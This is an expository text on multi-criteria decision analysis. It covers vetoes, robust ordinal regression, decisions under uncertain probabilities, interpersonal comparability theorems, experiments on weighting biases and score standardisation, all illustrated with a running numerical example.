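The analyst can soften the veto rule by requiring more than one objection. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs, in *Bipolar Preference Modelling and Aggregation in Decision Support*, set separate thresholds for supporting and opposing sources, so that a veto can require a sufficiently strong opposing group. Bouyssou and Pirlot suggest that several unfavourable differences could together block a comparison that none of them would block alone. However, if a veto in the running example required gaps of 60 or more on two sources, it would block no comparison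 in the cycle, and the cycle would return.

### Vetoes and ordinal information

When there is no indifference threshold, the concordance test needs only rankings, which is why people often describe outranking methods as ordinal. The veto test also needs the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose source 2 had given x, y and z scores of 0, 50 and 45 instead of 0, 100 and 55. The ranking is the same, but the gap between y and x is now below 60, so the veto disappears and x outranks y. If the scores express only a ranking, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

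The argument for a veto is that it needs much less information than an additive model. The client only has to say which disadvantages are intolerable on each source separately, and can do so by pointing to pairs of levels, without using numbers. Nobody has to say how many points on source 1 make up for a point on source 2.

This reduces the need for comparisons between sources but doesn't remove it altogether. Calling a gap on safety intolerable means that no cost saving, however large, could make up for it. This can be a more demanding judgement than setting a rate of exchange between safety and cost, and a client may hold it only until someone offers a large enough saving. An analyst who has only rankings cannot justify any particular veto threshold.

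## Keeping only the comparisons that every admissible view supports

An analyst who cannot justify a single veto threshold or set of weights can still identify the comparisons that hold for every reasonable choice. The overall relation contains only those comparisons, and every other pair stays incomparable.

The case for keeping only the comparisons that every admissible view supports is strongest when the sources conflict and nobody has given a reason for any particular exchange rate between them. Suppose one site is cheaper, another is safer, and the client has never said how much safety is worth. Ranking the two sites then requires a judgement that only the analyst has made, and the client can't tell it apart from the judgements he or she supplied. Declaring a tie also requires a judgement, namely that the sites are equally good. Outranking methods leave pairs incomparable too, but they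 do so because support is too weak or a veto blocks it, whereas here a pair is left unranked because admissible views disagree about it.

### Unanimity

The most cautious relation of this kind is the Pareto relation, in which x is at least as good as y only if it is at least as good according to every source. It needs no weights or scores, and it is transitive whenever the sources' relations are.

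In the running example, the sources never all agree on how to rank two different alternatives, so the Pareto relation only relates each alternative to itself. A rule with an oligarchy of all the sources ranks the three alternatives as tied, whereas the Pareto relation leaves them incomparable.

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, call this relation weak dominance and describe it as "usually very poor". Adding a source can only remove comparisons from it. If each source were equally likely to favour either of two alternatives, independently of the others, three sources would all agree a quarter of the time and ten sources one time in 512. Real criteria are often related, so they may agree more or less often than this.

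### Necessary and possible comparisons

Clients usually know something about trade-offs, even if they can't state exact weights. Suppose the scores in the running example measure strength of preference, and the client says only that every source should have at least a fifth of the total weight. Each weight is then at least 0.2, and the three add up to 1. The gap between two weighted totals is largest and smallest at the extremes, where one source has a weight of 0.6 and the others have 0.2:

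| Weights of sources 1, 2 and 3 | y minus x | y minus z | x minus z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 13 | 43 | 30 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 57 | 37 | −20 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Alternative y leads x by at least 13 points and z by at least 15, whatever the exact weights. Both comparisons are necessary, meaning that they hold in every admissible model. The gap between x and z runs from −20 to 30, so "x is at least as good as z" and its reverse are both possible (each holds in at least one admissible model) but not necessary. The client can choose y without deciding how x and z compare.

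In robust ordinal regression, a method by Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, the client compares a few familiar alternatives instead of stating weights. The analyst then considers every additive value function that reproduces those comparisons. These functions can have any shape, as long as a better score on a source never lowers the total. Earlier methods used only one of the compatible functions, chosen more or less arbitrarily.

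To test whether a is necessarily at least as good as b, a computer finds the compatible function U that is least favourable to a, which is the one that minimises U(a) − U(b). The comparison is necessary if this minimum is at least zero, and possible if the maximum is at least zero. The computer finds both values for every pair by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

One statement can settle pairs that the client never mentioned. Suppose the client prefers y, with scores of 60, 100 and 60, to x, with scores of 70, 0 and 65. Two other alternatives are p, with scores of 60, 100 and 40, and q, with scores of 70, 0 and 40. On sources 1 and 2, p has the same scores as y, and q has the same scores as x. The client preferred y even though it scored lower than x on source 3, and p and q are tied on that source, so every compatible function puts p above q.

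Greco and colleagues illustrate the method with a firm that is hiring a sales manager and scores candidates on sales experience, international experience and human qualities. The chief executive has interviewed four candidates and finds Ferret and Frechet equally good, Fourny worse and Fleichman worse still. He has said nothing about Martin, who scores 0, 24 and 73 against Ferret's 35, 62 and 25, so neither is better on every criterion. But Frechet, with 9, 62 and 88, beats Martin on all three, and Ferret is as good as Frechet. Ferret is therefore necessarily at least as good as Martin.

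Before the client makes any statements, the necessary relation is the Pareto relation. Each new statement that the current necessary relation doesn't already include adds at least one necessary comparison and removes at least one possible one, so the two relations converge. The necessary relation is always transitive. The possible relation is always complete but may be intransitive, because the comparisons in a chain may hold under different models. If the client is surer of some statements than of others, the analyst can compute one necessary relation from the firm statements and a larger one from all of them.

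Sometimes no additive function fits the client's statements, as when the client prefers y to x but q to p. The computer can then find the smallest sets of statements that the client could withdraw to restore consistency, and the client can decide whether any of those statements was a mistake. If none was, the additive form may be wrong for this client.

An infinite set of functions is hard to present, so *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) looks for the smallest set that reproduces both the necessary comparisons and the incomparabilities. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) aims to justify individual comparisons to the client, and calls reliance on the necessary relation a "conservative approach". Analysts also use necessary preference to check a function they have already fitted, as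 in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024).

### When the probabilities are uncertain

If the sources are scenarios, the unknown weights are probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) makes this distinction precise by dropping completeness. In its model, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

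Alice, who is considering the conference, still sees a two-in-three chance of an affordable later fare if the organisers accept her paper, but now she can say only that the chance of acceptance is between 20 and 50 per cent. The expected utility of buying her ticket now ranges from 20 to 50, that of waiting from 42 to 52.5, and that of not submitting is always 40. Whatever the chance of acceptance within that range, waiting is better than not submitting by at least 2 points and better than buying now by at least 2.5, so she should submit and wait. Her choice doesn't depend on whether buying now is better than not submitting, which she can't determine.

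Alice might also be unsure how much she would enjoy the conference. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecision about beliefs, which calls for a set of probabilities, from indecision about tastes, which calls for a set of utility functions. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports some experimental evidence for the first kind, in which preferences are incomplete because people hold several probabilities for the same event.

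### When people's gains are only roughly comparable

In 1970 Amartya Sen applied the same idea to stakeholders. Under his partial comparability, the analyst admits a range of exchange rates between one person's gains and another's, and keeps the comparisons of total welfare that hold for all of them. If nothing is known about the rates, this leaves only the Pareto relation, whereas exact rates let the analyst rank all the options by adding utilities. Sen pointed out that most people's views lie between these extremes. They are sure, for example, that the other Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, although they couldn't say by how much.

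Suppose the three sources in the running example are people who disagree about how much each person's points should count. Alternative y is sure to have a higher total than x as long as no one's points count more than about 6.7 times as much as anyone else's, and a higher total than z up to a ratio of 10.5. A committee that cannot agree on an exact ratio may well agree that no one's points count five times as much as anyone else's, which is enough to choose y. Ranking x above z requires much closer agreement, because x is sure to have the higher total only up to a ratio of about 1.17.

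Stakeholders may also disagree about how to weigh a common set of values. For this case, Slowinski, Mousseau and colleagues (2012) extended robust ordinal regression to groups. The analyst works out which comparisons are necessary and which are possible for each stakeholder separately, then checks whether each result holds for all stakeholders or only for some.

Let the sources now be values, and let there be two stakeholders. Anna requires every weight to be at least 0.2, as before. Boris insists that source 1 has at least half the weight and each of the others at least a tenth. For Boris, y is necessarily better than x, and x than z, by at least 1.5 and 12.5 points. Together they give:

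| Statement | Anna | Boris | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is at least as good as x | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary for all |
| x is at least as good as z | Possible | Necessary | Necessary for one, possible for all |
| z is at least as good as x | Possible | Impossible | Possible for one |
| z is at least as good as y | Impossible | Impossible | Possible for none |

The second row is useful in a negotiation because Boris is committed to x over z, and Anna could accept it without taking back anything she has said. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2013) point out in *Selection of a Representative Value Function for Robust Ordinal Regression* that the method assumes the stakeholders accept the same scores for the alternatives and disagree only about their value.

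### Middle grounds between stakeholders

In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) look for something weaker than unanimity. They start with what stakeholders say about particular cases, such as those in the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a car should save in an accident. One participant would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, while another has the opposite preference.

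Both participants could accept that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. The first participant is committed to this, because removing the dogs from the group with two adults only makes that group less attractive. The second participant may have chosen that group because of the dogs, and has said nothing that rules the comparison out.

A middle ground is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

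- It is consistent, and it says something that could be false.
- If the stakeholders' statements are all consistent with one another, it is equivalent to all of them together.
- Each statement in it is consistent with every single statement by every stakeholder.
- Each statement in it follows from what at least one stakeholder has said.
- No stronger set meets the other four conditions.

Consistency depends on which models of preference the analyst allows. George and Ozaki use lexicographic models, which compare alternatives on the most important feature first and use the next only to break a tie. They also use hierarchical models, which can combine several features at one level, for instance by counting all humans before counting children.

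A middle ground may not exist. In one example, two stakeholders each make a statement that can be true only if exactly one feature matters, and that feature differs between them. Every substantive conclusion that follows from one statement then contradicts the other.

Several middle grounds may also exist, and any two that differ in content contradict each other. Suppose Anna puts cost before noise and safety before appearance, while Boris reverses both priorities. Anna must prefer a site that is good only on cost and safety to one that is good only on noise and appearance. This preference is consistent with either of Boris's priorities alone, because the other pair of features could decide the comparison. It can therefore belong to a middle ground. The opposite preference, which follows from Boris's priorities, can belong to one by the same argument. The analyst would have to choose between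 the two preferences.

The example also shows a weakness in the third condition. Anna's preference passes even though Boris's two priorities together rule it out, because the condition checks his statements one at a time. George and Ozaki acknowledge this and leave open whether a stronger condition would give a unique result. So a middle ground, unlike a relation that requires unanimity, can contain a comparison that a stakeholder's full set of statements excludes.

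For lexicographic models, a computer can decide quickly whether a middle ground exists, since it has to check only two candidate statements per feature. Finding the middle ground can still take exponential time with George and Ozaki's algorithm. For hierarchical models, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. George and Ozaki see a middle ground as a first step in a discussion and don't claim that it is enough to make a decision. It preserves some agreement that a compromise ranking could lose.

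### Who decides which views are admissible

A necessary comparison is only as secure as the set of models behind it, and somebody has to choose that set. In the running example the result depends on the smallest weight the client allows:

| Smallest weight allowed | Necessary comparisons |
|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | None |
| From 0.08 to about 0.087 | y over z |
| From about 0.087 to about 0.314 | y over z, y over x |
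| From about 0.314 to 1/3 | y over z, y over x, x over z |

Which comparisons are necessary also depends on the kind of model. The table treats the sizes of score differences as meaningful. If the scores express only rankings, x's 10-point lead over y on source 1 could be worth almost all of that source's weight, and no comparison is necessary even with every weight at least 0.2. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) states the general pattern that a narrower class of models yields every comparison that a wider class does, and perhaps more. The paper treats this as an advantage of narrow classes because its aim is to predict preferences. For an analyst giving advice, the extra comparisons depend on an assumption that the client may not share.

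The analyst can reduce this problem by reporting how far the set can widen before a comparison fails. The client can rely on the ranking of y over x without defending a minimum weight of exactly 0.2, because any minimum above 0.087 gives the same ranking. A single weighted sum also depends on a choice of model, and it doesn't show which comparisons would hold under a different one.

### Sequences of choices

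When the preference relation is incomplete, a client can also make a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. Let z′ be z with one point more on each source. If each weight is at least 0.2, the gap between x and z′ runs from −21 to 29, so neither is necessarily better. The client may therefore swap z′ for x and later swap x for z. Neither swap is necessarily for the worse, but together they take the client from z′ to z, which is worse on every source.

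Bewley's model prevents this with an assumption he calls inertia, which is that a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. The client then keeps z′, because x is not better than z′ under every admissible set of weights. Michael Mandler described a related possibility in 2005, in which a person's underlying preferences are incomplete but their actual choices are complete and may be intransitive.

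The drawback of inertia is that the starting point can determine the choice. Suppose Alice widens her range for the chance of acceptance to between 10 and 60 per cent, so that no option beats any other throughout it. If she has already bought a returnable ticket, she keeps it, and if she has done nothing, she stays at home, although her beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases. When the sources are stakeholders, inertia also favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement.

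Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, adds that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn whether a new policy is better. He explores giving different treatments to different people and adjusting the share who receive each one as evidence comes in. This helps when choosing a medical treatment, but a firm choosing a factory site can't build part of the factory on each site to see which works best.

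### Completing the relation

This approach often settles enough comparisons, as it does with y in the running example, although the most common complaint about it is that it settles too few. When it does settle too few, the analyst can use the undecided pairs to choose what to ask next. But a client may run out of firm opinions before the relation is complete, and an examination board must still publish a ranking.

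Kadziński and colleagues propose selecting one representative value function for the group. This function makes the difference in score between two alternatives as large as possible when every stakeholder's models agree on which is better, and small when they don't. The client gets a score for each alternative and can still see which differences all the models support.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, use two relations, one for each stage of a decision. The first contains the preferences that a person could convince others to accept, and it may be incomplete. The second is complete and guides the actual choice, and it has only to be one that others can't convince the person is wrong. Two conditions link them:

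- Consistency: every comparison in the first relation also belongs to the second.
- Caution: if an uncertain option is not at least as good as a sure one in the first relation, the sure one is at least as good in the second.

If the first relation is Bewley's and both relations satisfy some standard axioms, the second must rank options by their lowest expected utility over the set of probabilities. With Alice's wider range, the lowest expected utility of waiting is 38.5. Under every probability, waiting is at least as good as any sure result worth 38.5 or less, so by consistency the second relation ranks waiting at least as high as that result. A sure result worth more than 38.5 is better than waiting under some probability, so by caution the second relation ranks that result at least as high as waiting. Waiting must therefore be worth exactly 38.5 in the second relation.

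Buying now has a minimum of 10, and not submitting is worth 40 for certain, so Alice stays at home. She avoids a possible loss of 1.5 points but gives up a possible gain of 16 from waiting. Gilboa and colleagues accept that caution is a demanding condition. Without it, Alice could apply the same rule to a smaller set of probabilities, such as 20 to 50 per cent, and she would submit and wait. They also admit that what counts as hard evidence for the first relation is ultimately subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, generalises their model to a person who considers several ways of completing the relation.

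This completion needs care when the sources are values or stakeholders, because each source may have its own arbitrary zero, whereas Alice's utilities all come from one scale. In the running example with weights of at least 0.2, the lowest weighted totals are 68 for y, 27 for x and 25 for z, so x ranks ahead of z. Adding 10 points to every alternative on source 1 leaves the differences between alternatives unchanged, and therefore the necessary comparisons too. But the lowest totals become 70 for y, 29 for x and 31 for z, so z now ranks ahead of x.

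## Can strengths of preference be compared across sources?

Adding 10 points to every alternative on source 1 reversed the order of x and z by their lowest totals, even though the differences between alternatives stayed the same. If the zero on source 1 is arbitrary, the client has no reason to act on either order. Measurement theory provides a general test for this problem, which also explains why Colorni and Tsoukiàs's first two checks separate counting from adding.

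### Scales and meaningful statements

The type of a scale depends on which changes to its numbers leave their meaning alone. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, describes three types:

- An ordinal scale permits any change that keeps the order. Some cities rate their air from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent), and the numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would do just as well.
- An interval scale permits multiplying every number by the same positive factor and adding the same constant, which is how degrees Celsius become degrees Fahrenheit.
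- A ratio scale has a true zero and permits only the multiplication, which is how kilograms become pounds.

A statement is meaningful if no permitted change affects whether it is true. For example, "20°C is twice as warm as 10°C" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But the rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice the rise from 5°C to 10°C in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

On source 1 of the running example, x, y and z score 70, 60 and 0. If the scale is ordinal, only the order x, y, z is meaningful. If it is an interval scale, the relative sizes of the differences are also meaningful, so the step from z to y is six times the step from y to x.

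With several sources, the analyst also has to know whether each source's scale can change separately. Dividing source 2's scores by ten preserves its ranking and the ratios between its differences, but it makes x win instead of y, as the discussion of weights showed. So "y has the highest total" is not meaningful if each source has its own arbitrary unit. Adding 500 to all of source 2's scores raises every total by 500 and doesn't change the ranking, so a sum needs a common unit but not a common zero.

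Ranking the alternatives by their lowest score makes different demands. In the running example y has a minimum of 60, while x and z each have a minimum of 0, so y wins. Three changes to the scores show how this rule differs from adding:

| Change | Highest total | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | y | y |
| Divide source 2's scores by ten | x | y |
| Subtract 100 from source 3's scores | y | z |
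| On every source, replace 0, 55, 60, 65, 70, 100 by 0, 1, 2, 50, 60, 61 | x | y |

Subtracting 100 from source 3's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it can't affect the order of the totals, but it makes source 3 look worst off under every alternative. The change in the last row applies to all the sources at once and keeps every comparison of levels, such as "source 1 is worse off under z than source 2 is", but it distorts the differences between scores.

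### What each kind of comparison permits

In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework by replacing each source's ranking with a number for each alternative. This let him study how the results depend on how much information the numbers carry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his main findings was that measuring strength of preference is not enough to avoid an impossibility result, and that the strengths must also be comparable between people.

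D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain why in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Independence requires the overall comparison of x and y to depend only on their scores, so each source contributes two numbers. If each source has its own arbitrary unit and zero, rescaling can turn its two numbers into any other two in the same order. Source 2's scores of 0 and 100 for x and y could become 0 and 1, or 64 and 65. The size of a gap is meaningful only relative to a third score, which the rule cannot use under independence. The rule can therefore use only the order of each source's two scores, so Arrow's theorem still applies. Giving the sources a common zero but separate units does not help either.

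However, D'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the sources have a common unit, adding the scores is the only rule that satisfies independence, anonymity and the Pareto condition. They adapted the result from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty.

The main step is to show that alternatives with equal totals must tie. For example, y has scores of 60, 100 and 60, and an alternative t has scores of 70, 70 and 80, so both total 220.

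1. Put each list in ascending order, which anonymity allows. This gives 60, 60, 100 for y and 70, 70, 80 for t.
2. In each position, subtract the lower of the two scores from both. This only moves a source's zero, so it can't change the comparison. It leaves 0, 0, 20 for y and 10, 10, 0 for t.
3. Reorder again, giving 0, 0, 20 and 0, 10, 10, and subtract again, giving 0, 0, 10 and 0, 10, 0.
4. Reorder once more. The lists are now identical, so y and t tie.

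If t had a higher total than y, the analyst could lower all of t's scores until the totals were equal. The lowered version would tie with y. By the Pareto condition, t is better than the lowered version, so t is also better than y.

Suppose instead that levels are comparable but differences are not, so we can say that one person is worse off than another but not how much either would gain from a change. D'Aspremont and Gevers add a separability condition, under which a source that is indifferent between all the alternatives can't influence the combined ranking. They prove that only two rules remain. One is leximin, which ranks alternatives by their lowest score, breaks ties by the second lowest, and so on. The other starts from the highest score and works down, and they exclude it with a minimal condition of equity. In the running example, leximin puts y first. It ranks x above z because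 both have a lowest score of 0, but x's second-lowest score is 65 and z's is 55.

Leximin gives extreme priority to the worst off. Suppose a policy change raises one person from 10 to 11, lowers another from 90 to 12, and leaves everyone else the same. Leximin favours the change. If only levels are comparable, the numbers 10, 11, 12 and 90 could just as well be 10, 80, 81 and 90, which would make the gain 70 and the loss 9, so there is no basis for calling the loss larger than the gain. Some people accept this priority on moral grounds, but a client might also accidentally end up with it by supplying information that rules out adding.

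Without separability, other rules based on levels are possible, such as ranking by the median score. This rule puts x first in the running example, with 65 against 60 for y and 55 for z. Separability excludes it because the level at which an indifferent source scores two alternatives can change their ranking. Suppose one source scores a and b at 70 and 60, another scores them at 40 and 50, and a third is indifferent. If the third source gives both alternatives 80, their medians are 70 and 60, so a wins. If it gives both 10, the medians are 40 and 50, so b wins.

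Median rules suit sources that use shared grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki used such grades to escape Arrow's theorem without measuring differences, and notes that Arrow came to see grading, late in life, as a possibility his framework had left out. This works only if "good" means roughly the same to everybody. If people have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

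When both levels and differences are comparable, the analyst can add the scores, use leximin or use a rule in between. In 1980 Kevin Roberts showed that this information also permits rules that start with the average score and correct it for inequality. For example, subtracting half the gap between the average and the lowest score gives 66.7 for y, 22.5 for x and 20.8 for z. D'Aspremont and Gevers suspected that anyone who can compare levels between people can also compare differences, so they thought full comparability was the only natural assumption if comparisons are allowed at all.

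Colorni and Tsoukiàs propose five checks that cover differences and whether they are commensurable, but not levels. An analyst who follows them could conclude that nothing is comparable and resort to counting, even though the client is sure that source 2 does very badly under x and that no source does badly under y. The analyst can avoid this by asking about levels separately.

### What comparability means for each kind of source

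When the sources are values, comparing differences means finding an exchange rate, as Thierry did when he said how much acceleration was worth €1,000 to him. The client makes the comparison and will live with its consequences, so at least one person's answers can count as evidence. Comparing levels is harder, because a statement like "this flat is worse on noise than on cost" makes sense only if each value has a standard, such as one level the client regards as neutral and another the client regards as good.

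When the sources are people, somebody has to compare one person's gains with another's. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe each person's utilities as a planner sees them, and the planner's view may be wrong or unwelcome. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002), they add that an observer has to choose comparable scores before applying the theory, that thoroughly rational observers can disagree totally about this choice, and that the theory can hardly settle their dispute. The theorems therefore establish which rules fit a given kind of comparison, but not whether anybody can make it. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, nevertheless consider such comparisons the most promising way to avoid Arrow's negative conclusion.

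Strengths of preference can be hard to compare across scenarios, even though the same person appears in all of them, because a result can be worth more in one scenario than in another. Suppose that if the organisers reject Alice's paper, differences between results matter twice as much to her as her original utilities implied. Suppose also that she now thinks rejection half as likely relative to the other scenarios. The probabilities become about 0.31, 0.15 and 0.54 instead of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Buying now, waiting and not submitting now have expected utilities of about 46, 70 and 62 instead of 30, 45.5 and 40. The two changes cancel out, so the ranking stays the same.

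Alice's choices among these options therefore can't show whether she considers rejection likely or cares a lot about what happens after a rejection. The analyst can separate the two only with other evidence, such as the conference's past acceptance rate, or by assuming that equal utilities mean the same in every scenario.

### Experiments on weights

Even when a comparison makes sense in principle, people may be unable to express it in numbers. The clearest test is to ask people to weight an attribute when its range is narrow, then ask again when the range is wide, and see how much they adjust. The weight should grow in proportion to the range.

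Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people adjust the weights of attributes to their ranges, and found too little adjustment with both methods they used. The shortfall was larger when people stated ratios of importance directly than when the experimenters inferred the weights by regression. Their index of adjustment is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler (2005) obtained the same mean, with a range from 0.07 to 0.73.

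The question the analyst asks makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared direct ratings of importance, swing weights and trade-offs in two experiments. Monat gives the index as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that people take the range into account to the extent that the task makes them compare differences on one attribute with differences on another.

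People often fail to adjust their weights to the range, but not always. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, found almost no adjustment, and Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found none in five of six experiments. In their sixth, which used made-up scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, people did adjust. Those scales meant nothing outside the experiment, so people had only the range they were shown to go by. With money or distance, they may already have their own range in mind. William Goldstein also found that students choosing apartments changed their weights with the range of rents.

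Monat shows what insufficient adjustment can do to a decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares three cars:

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

If the analyst rescales each row to run from 0 to 10, a saving of $200 earns ten points. With the original weights, the Cavalier scores 7, the Saturn about 4.1 and the Accord 3, so the buyer gives up the Accord, which is better in every other respect, to save about one per cent. Monat calculates that full adjustment would lower the weight on price to 0.179. The Accord then wins easily with about 8.2, against 2.4 for the Saturn and 1.8 for the Cavalier. But with an index of 0.62, as in Fischer's experiments with swing weights, price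 keeps a weight of 0.507 and the Cavalier still narrowly beats the Accord, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

Monat proposes fixing the ends of each scale at what the buyer considers very good and very bad in general, rather than at the best and worst options on the list. Small differences then stay small, and the weights don't have to change whenever the list does. However, the buyer still has to compare the full range on price with the full range on style once, and saying that "price matters most" doesn't make that comparison.

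Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the values. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight objectives at different levels of detail. Splitting an objective into parts tended to raise its total weight. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five studies of splitting. All five found that split and unsplit objectives received different weights, in some cases even after participants had been instructed to avoid this. When people weighed options for regulating a lake and river system, nearly all the local residents gave a group of attributes more weight the more parts it had, but most of the students did not.

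Some of this evidence comes from group averages, which can mislead. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that average weights tend towards equality even when individual weights don't. If half a group gives two attributes weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other half does the reverse, the averages are equal although nobody considers the attributes equally important. Splitting one attribute in two could then raise its average share of the weight from a half towards two-thirds, but this wouldn't show how any individual's weights changed.

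In a later experiment, Pöyhönen and colleagues (2001) looked at individuals and report, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, that splitting can lower an attribute's weight as well as raise it. They suggest that people's answers mainly reflect the order of importance and only partly its strength. If so, an analyst who multiplies these weights by scores is treating ordinal information as if it came from an interval or ratio scale.

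Another explanation is that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes twice, once all together and once group by group. The answers fitted a model of this kind, which Jacobi and Hobbs then used to correct the weights. In 61 real-world environmental and energy applications, Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency to give objectives equal weights. But when people weighted groups of objectives first and then the objectives within each group, the results seemed to depend on how many objectives each group had.

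Scenarios have the same problem. In a preregistered online experiment with real payments, Guhling and Römeis (2026) split one of the events that determined a gamble's payoffs into smaller events. The first split made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in that event, although the event's probability had not changed. Moving the new events to the right of the display reduced the effect by about 9 points.

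Trade-off questions perform best on ranges, but they are prone to anchoring bias. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people about apartments with three attributes. The weights depended on whether the trade-offs used the most or the least important attribute as the reference point. Using both reduced the bias.

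Much of the evidence fits the view that people asked about importance answer a different question, and they do better when the analyst makes them compare actual differences. So these experiments don't show that people have no exchange rates. But an index of 0.78 still falls short of full adjustment, so the analyst should treat a stated weight as a rough estimate and check whether changing it changes the recommendation.

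### Standardising the scores

In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) tries to make the scores comparable through arithmetic, using a method based on Jonathan Barzilai's theory of preference measurement. Barzilai treats preference scores as points on a line without a natural zero, so only ratios of differences are meaningful. Wolfert adds his own requirements for combining sources, including that differences be commensurate and that all sources share a reference point.

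He meets these requirements by standardising. For each source, the analyst subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. The overall score is a weighted sum of the results. Wolfert argues that this is the only admissible rule and that other common ones, including the ordinary weighted average, can't guarantee a valid decision. With equal weights, the running example becomes:

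| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.86 | −1.26 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| y | 0.54 | 1.18 | −1.22 | 0.50 |
| z | −1.40 | 0.08 | 1.22 | −0.10 |

Alternative y still wins, but z is now ahead of x. The scores from source 3 are close together, at 65, 60 and 70. Standardising enlarges these small gaps, so a point on source 3 counts about ten times as much as a point on source 2. If the sources are people, someone who is nearly indifferent gets as much influence as someone with a lot at stake.

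The method does have the advantage that changing the unit of any source does not change the ranking. Wolfert uses two jobs to show that a weighted average can lack this property. Job A scores 15 for growth and pays €50,000, while job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. With fixed weights of 0.6 on growth and 0.4 on salary, the weighted average favours A when salaries are in euros and B when they are in thousands of euros. But this reversal happens only because the weights stay the same when the unit changes, whereas exchange rates between growth and salary would change with the unit.

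Standardising favours B in either unit, but with only two alternatives it ignores the size of the gap. The better one always gets a standardised score of 1 and the other −1. Job A could pay €500,000 and B would still win by 0.6 to 0.4. The method was meant to take the size of differences into account, but here it is only a weighted vote. The same happens in the running example without z, where x beats y by two sources to one. Once z is added, y comes first and x last.

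The theorem about separate units explains why this had to happen. The standardised ranking does not depend on each source's own unit and zero, respects unanimity and has no dictator (unless one source has all or most of the weight), so it must violate independence. Its comparisons between sources come from the list of alternatives. In their 2002 chapter, d'Aspremont and Gevers note that a voting procedure can produce comparisons of utility as a by-product in this way, but they think the resulting ranking is unlikely to be adequate for judging what is good for society. Wolfert, who calls preference inherently contextual, may not regard dependence on the list as a fault, but a client probably will if the advice reverses when a losing option drops out.

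The requirement of invariance doesn't single out the standard deviation either. The analyst could instead stretch every source's scores to run from 0 to 100, which also removes the original unit and zero. When Wolfert applies both methods to the same five alternatives, stretching ties two of them for first place, while standardising puts one of the two ahead. He rejects stretching because it produces ties and lacks a common reference point, but a tie is not an inconsistency, and moving a source's zero can't change the order of the sums. The rankings differ only because the two methods use different units for each source. Wolfert says that the average and the standard deviation "carry no intrinsic preference meaning". If so, dividing by the standard deviation assumes, but can't establish, that one unit on source 1 is worth as much as one unit on source 2.

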